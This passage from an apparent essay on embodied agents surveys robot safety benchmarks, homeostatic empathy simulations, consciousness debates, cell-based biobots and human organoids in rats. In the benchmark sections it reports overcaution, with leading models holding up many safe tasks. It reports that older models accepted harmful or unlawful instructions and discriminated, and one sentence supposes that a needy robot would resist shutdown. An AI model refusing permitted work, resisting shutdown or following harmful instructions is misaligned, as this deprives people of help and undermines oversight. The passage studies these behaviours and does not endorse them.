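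In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, partly from records of American emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury from four options and judge how severe it would be. It also has to judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would remove, reduce or increase the risk, or leave it unchanged.

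GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting what an action would do, with a best score of 74%. Accuracy also dropped when they had to recognise dangers in video instead of text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller and faster models generally did worse, which is a problem because those are the models that fit inside a robot.

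The models were worst at staying within the limits of a particular body. For example, a robot might be able to lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model would have to look at a picture and point only to objects the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers violated these limits. Jindal and colleagues then gave one of Google's robotics models extra training that included just 200 examples of this kind, and its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. This suggests the models did badly because their training had included very little about grippers and payloads.

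Much of this is about competence more than ethics, but part of behaving well with a body is knowing what it can't do and when to ask for help. Someone who misjudges the weight of a box is just clumsy. It is reckless, though, for someone who knows they are bad at judging weights to swing a heavy box over a baby.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, test this more directly and on much newer models. Their benchmark has 1,632 tasks, illustrated with images from AI-generated videos of robots at work. Some tasks show one image, and others show a sequence in which a situation develops. For a sequence, the model must choose one of six responses: go ahead, refuse, ask for missing information, go ahead with precautions, fix a failure itself, or call a human. It should fix a failure itself only if the failure did no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy. An answer counts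 as correct only if the model also identifies the hazard (for instance, that it is handing someone a knife blade first) and proposes a suitable next action.

These are the results for four of the models on the sequences, in percent:

| Model | Fully correct decisions | Harmful goals accepted | Safe tasks held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
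| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.9 | 5.1 | 22.8 |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6 | 83.5 | 1.8 |

The two strongest models almost never agreed to a harmful goal. Their main weakness was excessive caution, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not go straight ahead with 42.1% of the safe tasks. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small model built for robots, rarely held up a safe task, but only because it went ahead with nearly everything. Caution can also do harm. A robot that won't carry an old man's medicine upstairs because stairs are dangerous has made a mistake that could hurt him.

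Recognising a danger also didn't guarantee a sensible response to it. When a sequence called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra both identified the risk and chose to take precautions, the precautions it proposed still failed 27.1% of the time. More safety training isn't an easy remedy either. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, its score on the sequences roughly doubled, but the share of fixable failures that it needlessly handed to a human rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. No real robot moved in any of these tests, so they measure decisions and not the outcomes of those decisions.

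A robot can also act unjustly without causing an accident. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested several highly rated language models on tasks that a robot might face among people, including rescue, help around the home, choosing a facial expression and deciding how close to stand. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". They also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, such as to take away someone's mobility aid, and every model failed the safety tests.

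These models are old, and the near-zero rates for the best models in Cui and colleagues' tests suggest that accepting openly harmful instructions has become much rarer. But those tests don't score discrimination, so they can't show that it has gone away. A body makes such prejudice worse, since a robot could keep its distance from someone or reach them last in a rescue. The prejudice presumably comes from human writing, so in this respect the robot's values are too similar to human values.

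None of these results makes the robot a full ethical agent. It can weigh reasons about as well as its planning model can, and adding motors doesn't strengthen the case that it is conscious or free. The people around it therefore have to answer for what it does. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport, which puts much of the responsibility on whoever deploys it. The company's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for a human when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026) points out that even a good result wouldn't certify the whole robot or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, so someone has to make those decisions and can be blamed for making them badly.

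### Whether the means of acting are part of moral agency

In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, the Oxford bioethicist Alex McKeown argues that the means by which an artificial agent acts are part of its agency, not just tools that its mind happens to have. McKeown discusses agents that are at least sentient, and thinks people are wrong to judge them by their minds alone. Moral agency includes what a being wants to do, which depends partly on what it is able to do, and that depends on its body.

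McKeown compares the mind to the engines of an aeroplane. The plane can't fly without them, but it is the plane that flies. Likewise, it is the whole being, not its brain or program, that thinks, chooses and suffers. Another example is a prisoner shackled to a cell wall. The prisoner's mind is intact, yet much of what is wrong with the shackles is that they stop the prisoner from acting on decisions.

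In the film *Her*, a different body leads to different values. Samantha, an intelligent operating system, falls in love with Theodore, a human. She is also in love with hundreds of other people and can talk to thousands of operating systems at once. She insists that this takes nothing away from her love for Theodore, but he can't understand how that could be true. Human ideas about fidelity make sense for creatures who can be in only one place at a time, so they don't fit Samantha.

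This is a good argument that the body shapes what an agent values and what others owe it, but a less convincing one that the means of acting partly *make* someone a moral agent. The shackled prisoner can do less as a moral agent but remains one, because the prisoner can still judge that the jailer is acting wrongly, decide to forgive the jailer, and be answerable for old crimes.

It is also unclear what counts as a body. McKeown borrows four senses from the philosopher Ron Chrisley: a system may be realised in some physical material, have a coherent physical structure, resemble an organism's body, or be alive. McKeown counts Samantha as having a coherent structure, made up of computers, phones and networks. But if that is enough for a body, a chatbot in a data centre arguably has one too, and the contrast between robots and software-only agents largely disappears.

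The same difficulty affects the stronger claim that McKeown defends against the bioethicist David Lawrence. In their debate in *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, McKeown argues that a mind needs a body because every mind and every body is physical. This doesn't follow, because not everything physical is a body, as McKeown admits. Lawrence replies that "body" often just means the kind of thing people recognise from their own case, and that nobody has given a good reason for treating one physical form as the one that matters.

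The link between a body and values remains. A robot that could replace a broken arm with a spare in five minutes might know that human arms are not like this, but a broken arm would be a minor nuisance in its own life. Some researchers have concluded that a machine should be easier to hurt.

### Machines with something to lose

Living things keep their temperature, water, energy and so on within the limits they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that feelings arise from it, so that hunger, for instance, is how a shortage of energy feels to the animal that has it. In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed applying the idea to machines. Instead of a tough robot that pursues its makers' goals, they wanted one with soft, vulnerable parts that had to look after itself. The route from such a machine to moral concern has roughly four steps:

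1. A machine with a vulnerable body has to keep certain conditions within limits, or it stops working.
2. Some events are therefore good or bad for the machine, whatever its makers want.
3. If the machine registers these events through something like feelings, it has motives of its own.
4. If it can also share in the good and bad states of others, it has a motive to help them.

The first two steps are fairly safe, but they don't establish much, since they are equally true of a wheat plant. McKeown distinguishes what matters *for* a thing from what matters *to* it. Harvesting matters for the wheat, because it ends the wheat's growth, but it doesn't matter to the wheat, which has no point of view. An empty battery matters for a robot. Step three assumes that it could also matter to the robot.

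Step four, from need to kindness, doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Many animals feel hunger keenly but don't care at all about the hunger of their prey. Kindness requires something besides need, and a set of simulations suggests what that might be.

### Simulated agents that share food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) modelled an experiment in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. In the simplest version, an agent called the Possessor has the food and an agent called the Partner can do nothing. Each has either high or low energy. At every time step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The run ends if either agent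 stays low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the reduction in its "drive", a measure of how far its condition is from the ideal. With the values that Yoshida and Man chose, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and about 3.0 when it is low. The Possessor therefore gets a reward of about -2.9 for becoming hungry and about +2.9 for eating when hungry.

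They compared four versions of the Possessor, with 20 training runs of each. Cognitive empathy here means only that the Possessor can detect the Partner's energy level. Affective empathy means that the Partner's drive counts towards the Possessor's own, at half weight:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

| Condition | Detects the Partner's energy | Partner's drive added to its own | What the Possessor learned |
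|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was low |

The arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Passing the food reduces the total drive by about 1.5 (half of 2.9), but it leaves the Possessor with a 10% chance of going hungry, an expected loss of about 0.3. Looking one step ahead, a coupled Possessor therefore does better by passing. An uncoupled Possessor would get none of the benefit and still run the risk, so it keeps eating however clearly it detects that the Partner is starving. If both are hungry, even a coupled Possessor gains more by eating first.

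Harder versions gave the same pattern. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other end. In another, both agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Only coupled agents learned to rescue each other. The field version is the most interesting because each agent had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, since it might need rescuing itself. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so perhaps the selfish reason was too weak to learn from.

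In all of these tests, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's internal state directly. Yoshida and Man then ran a more realistic test in which each agent displayed a set of numbers that worked like a facial expression. The Possessor learned which of its own expressions went with which of its own states, and used this to infer the Partner's state from the Partner's expression. In the row of five positions, groups with full empathy that read expressions this way lasted 2,812 steps on average, compared with 342 for those with only cognitive empathy.

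It worked because both agents expressed their states in exactly the same way. A robot can't assume this about people, who don't show hunger the way a robot shows a low battery. It would have to learn human expressions from humans, and could then add human distress to its own drive without ever having been in a similar state.

The simulations are good evidence that having needs doesn't make an agent kind, and neither does knowing about someone else's needs. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) likewise conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis to help others.

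The positive result is not very surprising, because the agent was rewarded for keeping its partner fed. Two researchers chose the factor of 0.5, which sets how much the partner's hunger counts. At zero the agent is selfish, and at one it counts its partner's hunger as heavily as its own. With a negative factor it would presumably learn to keep its partner hungry, even though its own body would be as vulnerable as before.

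The agents are also tiny: in the food-sharing version, the network's hidden layer has 16 units, and hardly anyone would think it feels anything. So "empathy" and "distress" are names for terms in an equation, and these agents help each other without any felt need. This counts in favour of Semler's view that an agent could have moral motives without feelings, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes that the simulations show feelings motivating the agents.

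### Whether the need has to be alive

In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, the philosopher Steve Torrance sets out what he calls the organic view. It holds that moral agency requires "empathic rationality", that an agent must be sentient to have it, and that sentience requires biologically based self-organisation and self-maintenance. On this view, a humanoid robot run by a conventional computer would be unlikely to be sentient, however clever it was. Without sentience, it would be neither a full moral agent nor something that deserved moral concern for its own sake. Torrance argues that people who work on machine ethics should take the view seriously, but he doesn't insist that it is correct.

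The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed the best-known current case for a connection between consciousness and life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends a version of biological naturalism on which only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He aims to weaken what he calls computational functionalism, the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, but he doesn't claim to prove that a conscious artefact is impossible.

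Intelligence is about what a system does, which is a separate question from whether the system is conscious, meaning whether being that system feels like anything. People expect a more intelligent machine to be more conscious partly because language and reasoning go together with consciousness in humans.

The other part concerns what brains do. Digital computation depends on the order of its steps, but not on how long they take. Brains may depend on precise timing, continuous electromagnetic fields, and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, also need particular materials. Someone can therefore accept functionalism and still deny that a digital computer performs the functions a mind requires. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation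 of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. It also quotes Seth's claim that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation", from the essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*.

On Seth's view, giving a language model a robot body changes little. Apollo 2 has arms and legs, but its processing is still conventional computation. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and allows that life need not be based on carbon.

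Functionalists can reply that self-maintenance is something a system does, so engineers can build it. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth appeals to may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and concludes that nobody is likely to be able to set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

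How good this reply is depends on what self-maintenance means. If it means keeping a quantity near a target, Yoshida and Man's agents already do it, but so does a thermostat, and few people think thermostats feel the cold. Yoshida and Man also require vulnerability, meaning that an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition gets worse. For example, an agent in the field ran so low on energy that it couldn't walk to the food. A real robot could easily be vulnerable in this way if its battery powers the motors it uses to reach the charger.

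A living cell constantly rebuilds the parts that do the rebuilding, so no part of it is separate from the process of staying alive. In an ordinary robot, the program that manages the battery is separate from the battery, and an engineer could copy it to another machine before the first one ran down. A robot that rebuilt itself as a cell does would not contradict Seth's view. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

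The disagreement is therefore about whether simulated self-maintenance could support consciousness. Critics of conscious AI often point out that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. A participant in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really adds. An agent whose metabolism exists only as numbers might be conscious if consciousness is like addition, but can't be if it is like rain. Neither comparison settles which it is like. A robot with a real battery and parts that wear out avoids part of the problem because its shortages are not simulated, but its computations about them might still be the wrong kind of process.

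### Whether a body supplies a motive

A body gives an agent the means to help and harm, and can give it something to lose, but it doesn't supply moral motivation. Yoshida and Man's selfish agents were as vulnerable as the helpful ones, yet they let their partners starve. The difference came from the coupling, and designers could write a similar reward term for an agent with no body, for instance by rewarding a software assistant when its user's health improves.

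In people, too, concern for others may not come from having a body. A psychopath's body can be hurt like anyone else's, yet he has little concern for other people. Evolution gave most humans both a body and some concern for others, so it is easy to think that having the body produces the concern.

Having something to lose might still help with moral *understanding*. A machine that had lacked something it needed might better understand why it is wrong to take food from the hungry. But this would work only if the machine felt the lack, and Seth and the functionalists disagree about whether a machine could.

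Giving a robot needs also creates problems. A robot that must keep itself charged has a reason to compete with people for electricity and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. With a coupling of one half, it would recharge itself before attending to a person in equal need. It would not obviously be responsible for this, because somebody else chose the number, and by Hakli and Mäkelä's argument the blame belongs mostly to whoever chose it. If the machine really felt its needs, its makers would also have created something they could wrong, perhaps just by leaving it uncharged.

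Designers who only want a robot to treat people well therefore have little reason to give it needs of its own. They would do better to work on its concern for others and its judgment about hazards such as knives, stairs and hot coffee. The stronger reason to build a vulnerable machine is to find out whether it could feel anything, but if Torrance and Seth are right, metal and batteries are poor materials for that.

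## Robots made of living cells, and human brain tissue in rats

Robots can also be made of living cells instead of metal and batteries. Cells use energy, repair damage and die, so a robot made of them has something to lose from the start, and on Torrance's and Seth's views it is the kind of thing that could have feelings. But the cell robots biologists have built so far are tiny and do very little. Human brain tissue growing inside a rat is more troubling, because it connects to an animal that already feels and wants things.

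### Robots built from frog and human cells

Scientists at Tufts University created the first xenobots in 2020, from the cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* describes how researchers take cells from a frog embryo and sculpt them into a shape chosen by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs in a virtual world and keeps the best ones. A simpler kind needs no sculpting, because a piece of embryonic skin closes into a ball within 30 minutes. By the third day it has grown cilia, tiny beating hairs that push it through the water. It can't eat, and lives for nine or ten days on the yolk in its cells.

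The Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells* reports that xenobots can find their way along passages, collect material, heal their injuries and replicate for a few cycles. They replicate by gathering loose cells, which form new xenobots. A xenobot made of skin has no nervous system, although its behaviour sounds purposeful. Its cilia beat spontaneously, and biologists think serotonin from neighbouring skin cells speeds them up. Nobody knows how much a xenobot can learn.

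In *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) introduced a human version, the anthrobot. They make it as follows:

1. A single cell from an adult's airway goes into a gel, where it divides for two weeks and forms a ball with cilia on the inside.
2. The researchers dissolve the gel and move the ball to a dish that it can't stick to.
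3. Over about a week the ball turns inside out, and it may then start to swim.

Nobody edits the cells' genes or shapes the ball by hand. Anthrobots are 30 to 500 micrometres across and live for 45 to 60 days. Those that move swim at 5 to 50 micrometres per second, but about half of the 2,281 the team checked never moved.

An anthrobot's body shape predicts much of how it moves. In a small round one with cilia all over, the cilia's pushes tend to cancel out, so it stays put or wiggles. Most anthrobots that swam in circles had their cilia bunched together, while most that swam straight were larger and had cilia all over. In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) say they still don't know the rules governing the motion. They also stabbed anthrobots with a needle, and 16 of 23 regained their original shape, mostly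 within 20 minutes.

Gumuskaya and Srivastava's team grew a sheet of human neurons, scratched a gap in it, and laid a clump of fused anthrobots across the gap as a bridge. In five of ten trials the bridge stayed attached to both sides for three days, and in all five the neurons beneath it closed the gap. The researchers chose where to put the bridge, and nothing suggests that the anthrobots detected an injury or tried to mend it. Although the result looks like an act of kindness, the anthrobots are only ethical-impact agents in Moor's terms.

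Xenobots and anthrobots are artificial by Himma's test. The xenobots' copies are a harder case, because the immediate maker of a copy is another xenobot, which has no intentions. Xenobots and anthrobots also come closer than an ordinary robot to what enactivists mean by an agent, because they form and repair their own boundaries. That is still far from making moral judgments, so the people who make and use them are responsible for any harm. This could matter in practice, since Gumuskaya and colleagues hope to use anthrobots inside patients. A doctor who released them there without knowing how they would move could not reasonably blame them for the harm they caused.

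### Frog robots with nerve cells

In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) took the next step by adding neurons to robots made of frog cells, which they called neurobots. They took tissue from about 50 embryos and kept its cells apart for three hours, which makes them develop into neurons. They then put a clump of these cells inside a piece of embryonic skin before the skin closed. The neurons grew branches towards one another and towards the skin, and imaging showed that the neurons were active.

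The team compared how neurobots and plain frog-skin robots moved by counting the distinct rhythms in each robot's path. A steady circle counted as one rhythm. Neurobots' paths had more rhythms on average. One of the 47 neurobots didn't move, compared with six of the 48 plain robots.

The evidence that the neurons steered the robots is mixed. Robots with an implant of non-neural cells also moved in somewhat more complex ways, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neurobots with more nerve growth didn't have more complex paths. The neurons also changed the robots' bodies. Neurobots with denser nerve growth had fewer ciliated cells for their size, which could itself affect how they swam.

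A drug test gives the best reason to think that the neurons matter. The drug causes seizures in animals by blocking a signal that normally quiets neurons. It made the paths of nearly all the plain robots simpler, but those of most neurobots more complex. Because the drug also affected robots without neurons, the test doesn't prove that the neurons were in control. Neurobots also had more active genes for vision, but nobody has shown that they can see.

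Fotowat and colleagues cite theoretical work proposing that nervous systems first evolved to coordinate movement, not for complex thought. If later experiments showed that a neurobot's neurons adjust its cilia, the neurobot would have a nervous system in that early sense, but nothing that could count as a reason for going left instead of right.

### Replacing a motor with muscle

Some robots use living tissue only as a motor. *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots* (2025) describes robots with skeletal muscle on printed skeletons, and others with heart muscle cells lined up on thin plastic films. In 2012, Nawroth and colleagues built a well-known example, an artificial jellyfish that reproduces a real jellyfish's swimming stroke. Fotowat and colleagues note that robots of this type need outside stimulation to move. The muscle supplies the force, and something else, which could be an ordinary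 computer, controls when it contracts.

To see what difference this makes to ethics, imagine a kitchen robot that has to pass someone a knife. A program looks at the camera image, decides to offer the handle, and sends a command to the arm. Engineers could put living tissue into this robot in several places:

| Version of the robot | What decides which end to offer | What moves the arm | Could the decision change? |
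|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Program | Electric motor | |
| With muscle | The same program | Living muscle | No, if the muscle performs like the motor |
| With neurons as a cable | The same program | Motor, after neurons pass on the command | No, though the neurons might garble the command |
| With neurons in the controller | Program and neurons together | Electric motor | Yes |

In the version with muscle, the program gets the same image and applies the same rules, so it gives the same answer. A real muscle would differ from a motor, for instance by getting tired, and a good program would take that into account. It might put the knife down because the arm was about to give way, but it would be applying the same standards to new facts, as a person with a sprained wrist does.

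In the last version, the neurons help determine the answer. If their activity changes with experience, the robot might offer the handle more reliably, or it might start offering the blade. Neither change would show that the neurons understood anything about cuts. The living tissue's function is therefore what matters for judgment, and researchers can't identify that function just by knowing that the tissue is alive, or even that it is neural. For neural tissue, they have to trace its connections and see what happens when they activate it.

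### Human neurons in a rat's brain

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew organoids resembling human cerebral cortex from stem cells and transplanted them into the brains of rats three to seven days old. The rats lacked a normal immune system, so they were less likely to reject the tissue. The researchers placed the organoids in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Its incoming connections are still forming at that age, which gave the human cells a better chance of connecting with the rat's brain cells.

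About two months later, scans showed the graft in 81% of the rats, and grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months. Rat blood vessels grew into them. The human neurons became far larger than neurons of the same age grown in a dish, and their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, had six times the total length.

Signals also passed in both directions between the human and rat cells. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, about 54% of the human neurons they had identified became more active. The human cells sent fibres to many parts of the rat's brain, and activating those fibres triggered responses in rat neurons.

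The best-known experiment tested whether the human cells could affect the rats' behaviour. The team altered the cells so that blue light would activate them, and ran an optical fibre into the graft. They switched on blue or red light for five seconds at a time, in random order. A rat got water only if it licked during the blue light. On the first day the rats licked equally during both colours. By day 15, 89% of the rats with light-sensitive grafts had learned to lick more during the blue light. None of the control rats, whose grafts didn't respond to light, had learned to do this.

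Revah and colleagues correctly conclude that the human cells can drive reward-seeking behaviour, but the desire for water was presumably the rats' own rather than a human one. The light didn't prompt this behaviour on the first day, so activating the graft didn't by itself make the rats want water. They had to learn that this activity meant water was available, much as a dog learns what the sound of a tin opener means.

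The graft was also a poor copy of human cortex, with no obvious layers and none of the cells that normally inhibit other neurons. The rats had no detectable problems with movement or memory, and nothing in the results suggests that they thought in a more human way.

Later work has extended these findings to vision and brain injury, and to hosts that are adults rather than newborns. *Organoid Brain-Machine-Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* (2026) describes grafts in the visual cortex of adult mice, where many of the human neurons responded selectively to flashing lights and striped patterns. *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology* (2026) reports that grafts have also connected with the injured visual system of adult rats.

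Some grafts restore abilities that the animal has lost. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues put human midbrain organoids into mice with chemically damaged brains, and that the mice partly recovered their movement. The mice's own goals presumably still directed that movement.

### Why the rat is neither artificial nor human

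By Himma's test, the organoid is artificial but the rat is not, because it came from a mother rat and was already alive when the scientists operated. The rat therefore isn't a hybrid agent either. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes a distinction between putting machines on organisms, such as electronics on a cockroach, and putting biological parts on robots, such as insect antennae that serve as scent sensors. The rat fits neither description, because both the graft and the host are biological. It is a chimera, an animal with cells from more than one species.

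Calling a rat human because it has human brain tissue would also be odd. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, point out that a woman with a pig's valve in her heart is technically a chimera too, yet almost everyone would give her the same moral status as any other adult. A brain graft could matter more than a heart valve, but only if it changed what the animal could think or feel.

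Anthrobots show even more clearly that human cells are not enough to make a person. Every cell in an anthrobot has an unedited human genome, yet nobody thinks an anthrobot is a person. A genome alone doesn't determine what its cells will form. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* notes that a single frog genome can produce either a tadpole or a xenobot.

### Degrees of moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Most people give ordinary adult humans full moral status and animals a lower status. Clarke and Savulescu argue that species membership is a poor basis for assigning moral status. They discuss the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. It seems to deserve the same status as the child, although it is still a chimpanzee.

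The example suggests judging grafted animals by their abilities, not by how many human cells they have. A rat that could plan for the distant future would have a much stronger claim to protection than an ordinary rat, whether or not its neurons were human. McMahan also allows for a moral status between that of most animals and that of adult humans, so an altered rat could deserve more protection without having to be treated as a person. It still wouldn't be a moral agent unless it could understand right and wrong.

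Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, likewise think that the kind of body a being has shouldn't decide its moral status, and they favour a theory on which status comes in degrees. But they resist the assumption that only minds matter. If astronomers found microbes on another planet, people would not destroy them as casually as they kill bacteria with antibiotics. This may be because the microbes would be useful to science, but Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think they might also be worth preserving for their own sake. If so, the same could be true of some artificial life on Earth.

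This is a weak argument for protecting individual xenobots or anthrobots. Alien microbes appeal to people largely because they would be unique, and people would probably feel differently about the billionth one in a dish. Gumuskaya and colleagues used roughly 1,800 newly formed anthrobots for part of one study of gene activity. If the value lies in this form of life existing, using up 1,800 anthrobots does little damage as long as people can make more.

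Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's other argument applies better to the rats. They suggest that someone who creates a being with moral status may owe it more than a stranger would, as a parent does, partly because the being never agreed to be vulnerable. Although scientists didn't create the rat, they put it in a new and risky condition, so they have a special responsibility for how it fares. They also have to answer for what it does, since a rat can't be blamed.

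It is less clear what to do about future animals with larger or better-organised grafts. Clarke and Savulescu discuss an argument by Jason Robert and Françoise Baylis that an important reason not to mix humans and animals is that people could be confused about what they owe the resulting creatures. They reply that many people already live with similar confusion about human embryos and patients in a persistent vegetative state.

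They also offer a rule for choosing which of two beings to rescue when it's uncertain whether they have equal status. Other things being equal, it isn't wrong to rescue the one that might have higher status than the other and certainly doesn't have lower. By this rule, someone who could save only one of two rats from a fire should save the one whose graft might have given it a richer mind.

Other things are rarely equal in a laboratory. Revah and colleagues also grafted tissue grown from the cells of three patients with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disease. The neurons branched abnormally, a defect that didn't show up in a dish and could help researchers understand the disease. We can't use the rescue rule to decide how much possible suffering in a rat that knowledge would justify. Scientists could reduce the uncertainty by testing whether grafts change what the animals can feel or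 understand, but if a graft did change this, the experiment would be harder to defend.

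## Human neurons on a chip that steer a robot

Unlike human neurons in a rat's brain, which belong to an animal that already wants water, neurons on a chip must get their goals from somewhere else. In October 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs showed a robot dog that lab-grown human neurons could direct to a target on a simple map. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that the technology isn't particularly fast or efficient yet. Brett Kagan, a co-founder of the company, argues that robots already walk and run very well but still struggle to decide where and when to do it. So presumably the neurons choose a direction and ordinary software moves the legs.

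Nield gives no success rate for the dog. The detailed evidence comes from a simulation that Cortical Labs ran with Honda Research Institute Europe. In it, neurons on the same kind of chip steered an imaginary creature around a grid.

### From stem cells to an action

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the simulation, which works as a loop:

1. **Growing the neurons.** Biologists start with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that they have returned to a state from which they can become almost any kind of cell. They turn these into neurons like those of the cortex and, for some chips, the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Each chip gets 100,000 or 200,000 neurons, which then mature for about two months.
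2. **Connecting them.** The chip has 60 electrodes that can stimulate neurons and detect when neurons nearby fire. It goes into a CL1, a machine made by Cortical Labs that keeps the cells alive and links them to a computer.
3. **Encoding.** A program turns information about the task into electrical pulses.
4. **Response.** The pulses make some neurons fire, and these set off others.
5. **Decoding.** A second program counts the firing in different parts of the chip and turns the counts into an action.
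6. **Feedback.** The neurons receive more pulses, which depend on how the action turned out. These can change how the neurons respond next time.

Zhou and colleagues write the middle of this loop as a formula, which in simplified form is:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here e turns the task information x into pulses, b is what the neurons do with the pulses, and d turns their firing into an action y. Engineers write e and d, and both stay fixed during a trial. Nobody can write down b, and it is the only part that learns. If the same x leads to a better y at the end of a trial than at the start, the neurons must have changed.

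### One step on the grid

The creature lives on a six-by-six grid and has to find food, which gives off an odour that is stronger nearby. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right. Its only sensory input is one number, which gives the direction of the strongest odour.

The encoding program converts that number into a pulse rate. In one of the successful settings the lowest rate is 4 pulses per second and the highest is 40, so the rule is:

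pulses per second = 4 + 36 × (x + 1) / 2

| Sensor value (x) | Where the odour is strongest | Pulses per second | Matching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | Left | 4 | Turn left |
| 0 | Straight ahead | 22 | Move forward |
| +1 | Right or behind | 40 | Turn right |

Suppose the food is straight ahead. The sensor value is 0, so every electrode in a central region of the chip delivers 22 pulses per second for two seconds. Three other regions, all equally far from the centre, stand for the three actions. The decoding program compares the firing in each region with that region's normal level. If the "forward" region is 30% above normal, "left" is 10% above and "right" is at its normal level, the creature moves forward.

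The odour is now stronger, so the neurons get five short, regular bursts of pulses. If the creature had hit a wall, the neurons would have got pulses at random times from randomly chosen electrodes. Feedback lasts twice as long as the original signal, so the whole step takes about six seconds.

All the central electrodes pulse together, and nothing in the set-up links a slow rhythm to the "left" region. The neurons have to form that link themselves, so this is a reasonable test of learning.

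The scoring seems oddly unfavourable to turns, though. The creature gets 2 points for reaching the food and loses 0.2 for hitting a wall; otherwise, its score is the change in the strength of the odour. If it turns without leaving its square, the odour presumably stays the same, so it scores zero and the neurons get random pulses, even if the turn was correct. This may partly explain why they mostly learned when to move forward.

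### How well the neurons learned

Finding a signal that the neurons could learn from took a lot of trial and error. Zhou and colleagues varied six features of the pulses and their timing, which gave 1,296 combinations. They tried these on 16 cultures (separate batches of neurons, each on its own chip), then tested the most promising 64 on another 10. The 26 cultures spent over 4,000 hours on the task. Only 12 combinations produced consistent learning, and they were similar to one another. All used the same lowest pulse rate and current strength, for instance.

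Cultures that played five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes' rest in between, scored higher than cultures that played 150 steps in a row. The table shows how often the action matched the sensor value in the version with breaks. Random choices would match about 33% of the time.

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
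| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Best settings, with the action regions shuffled | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without neurons | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

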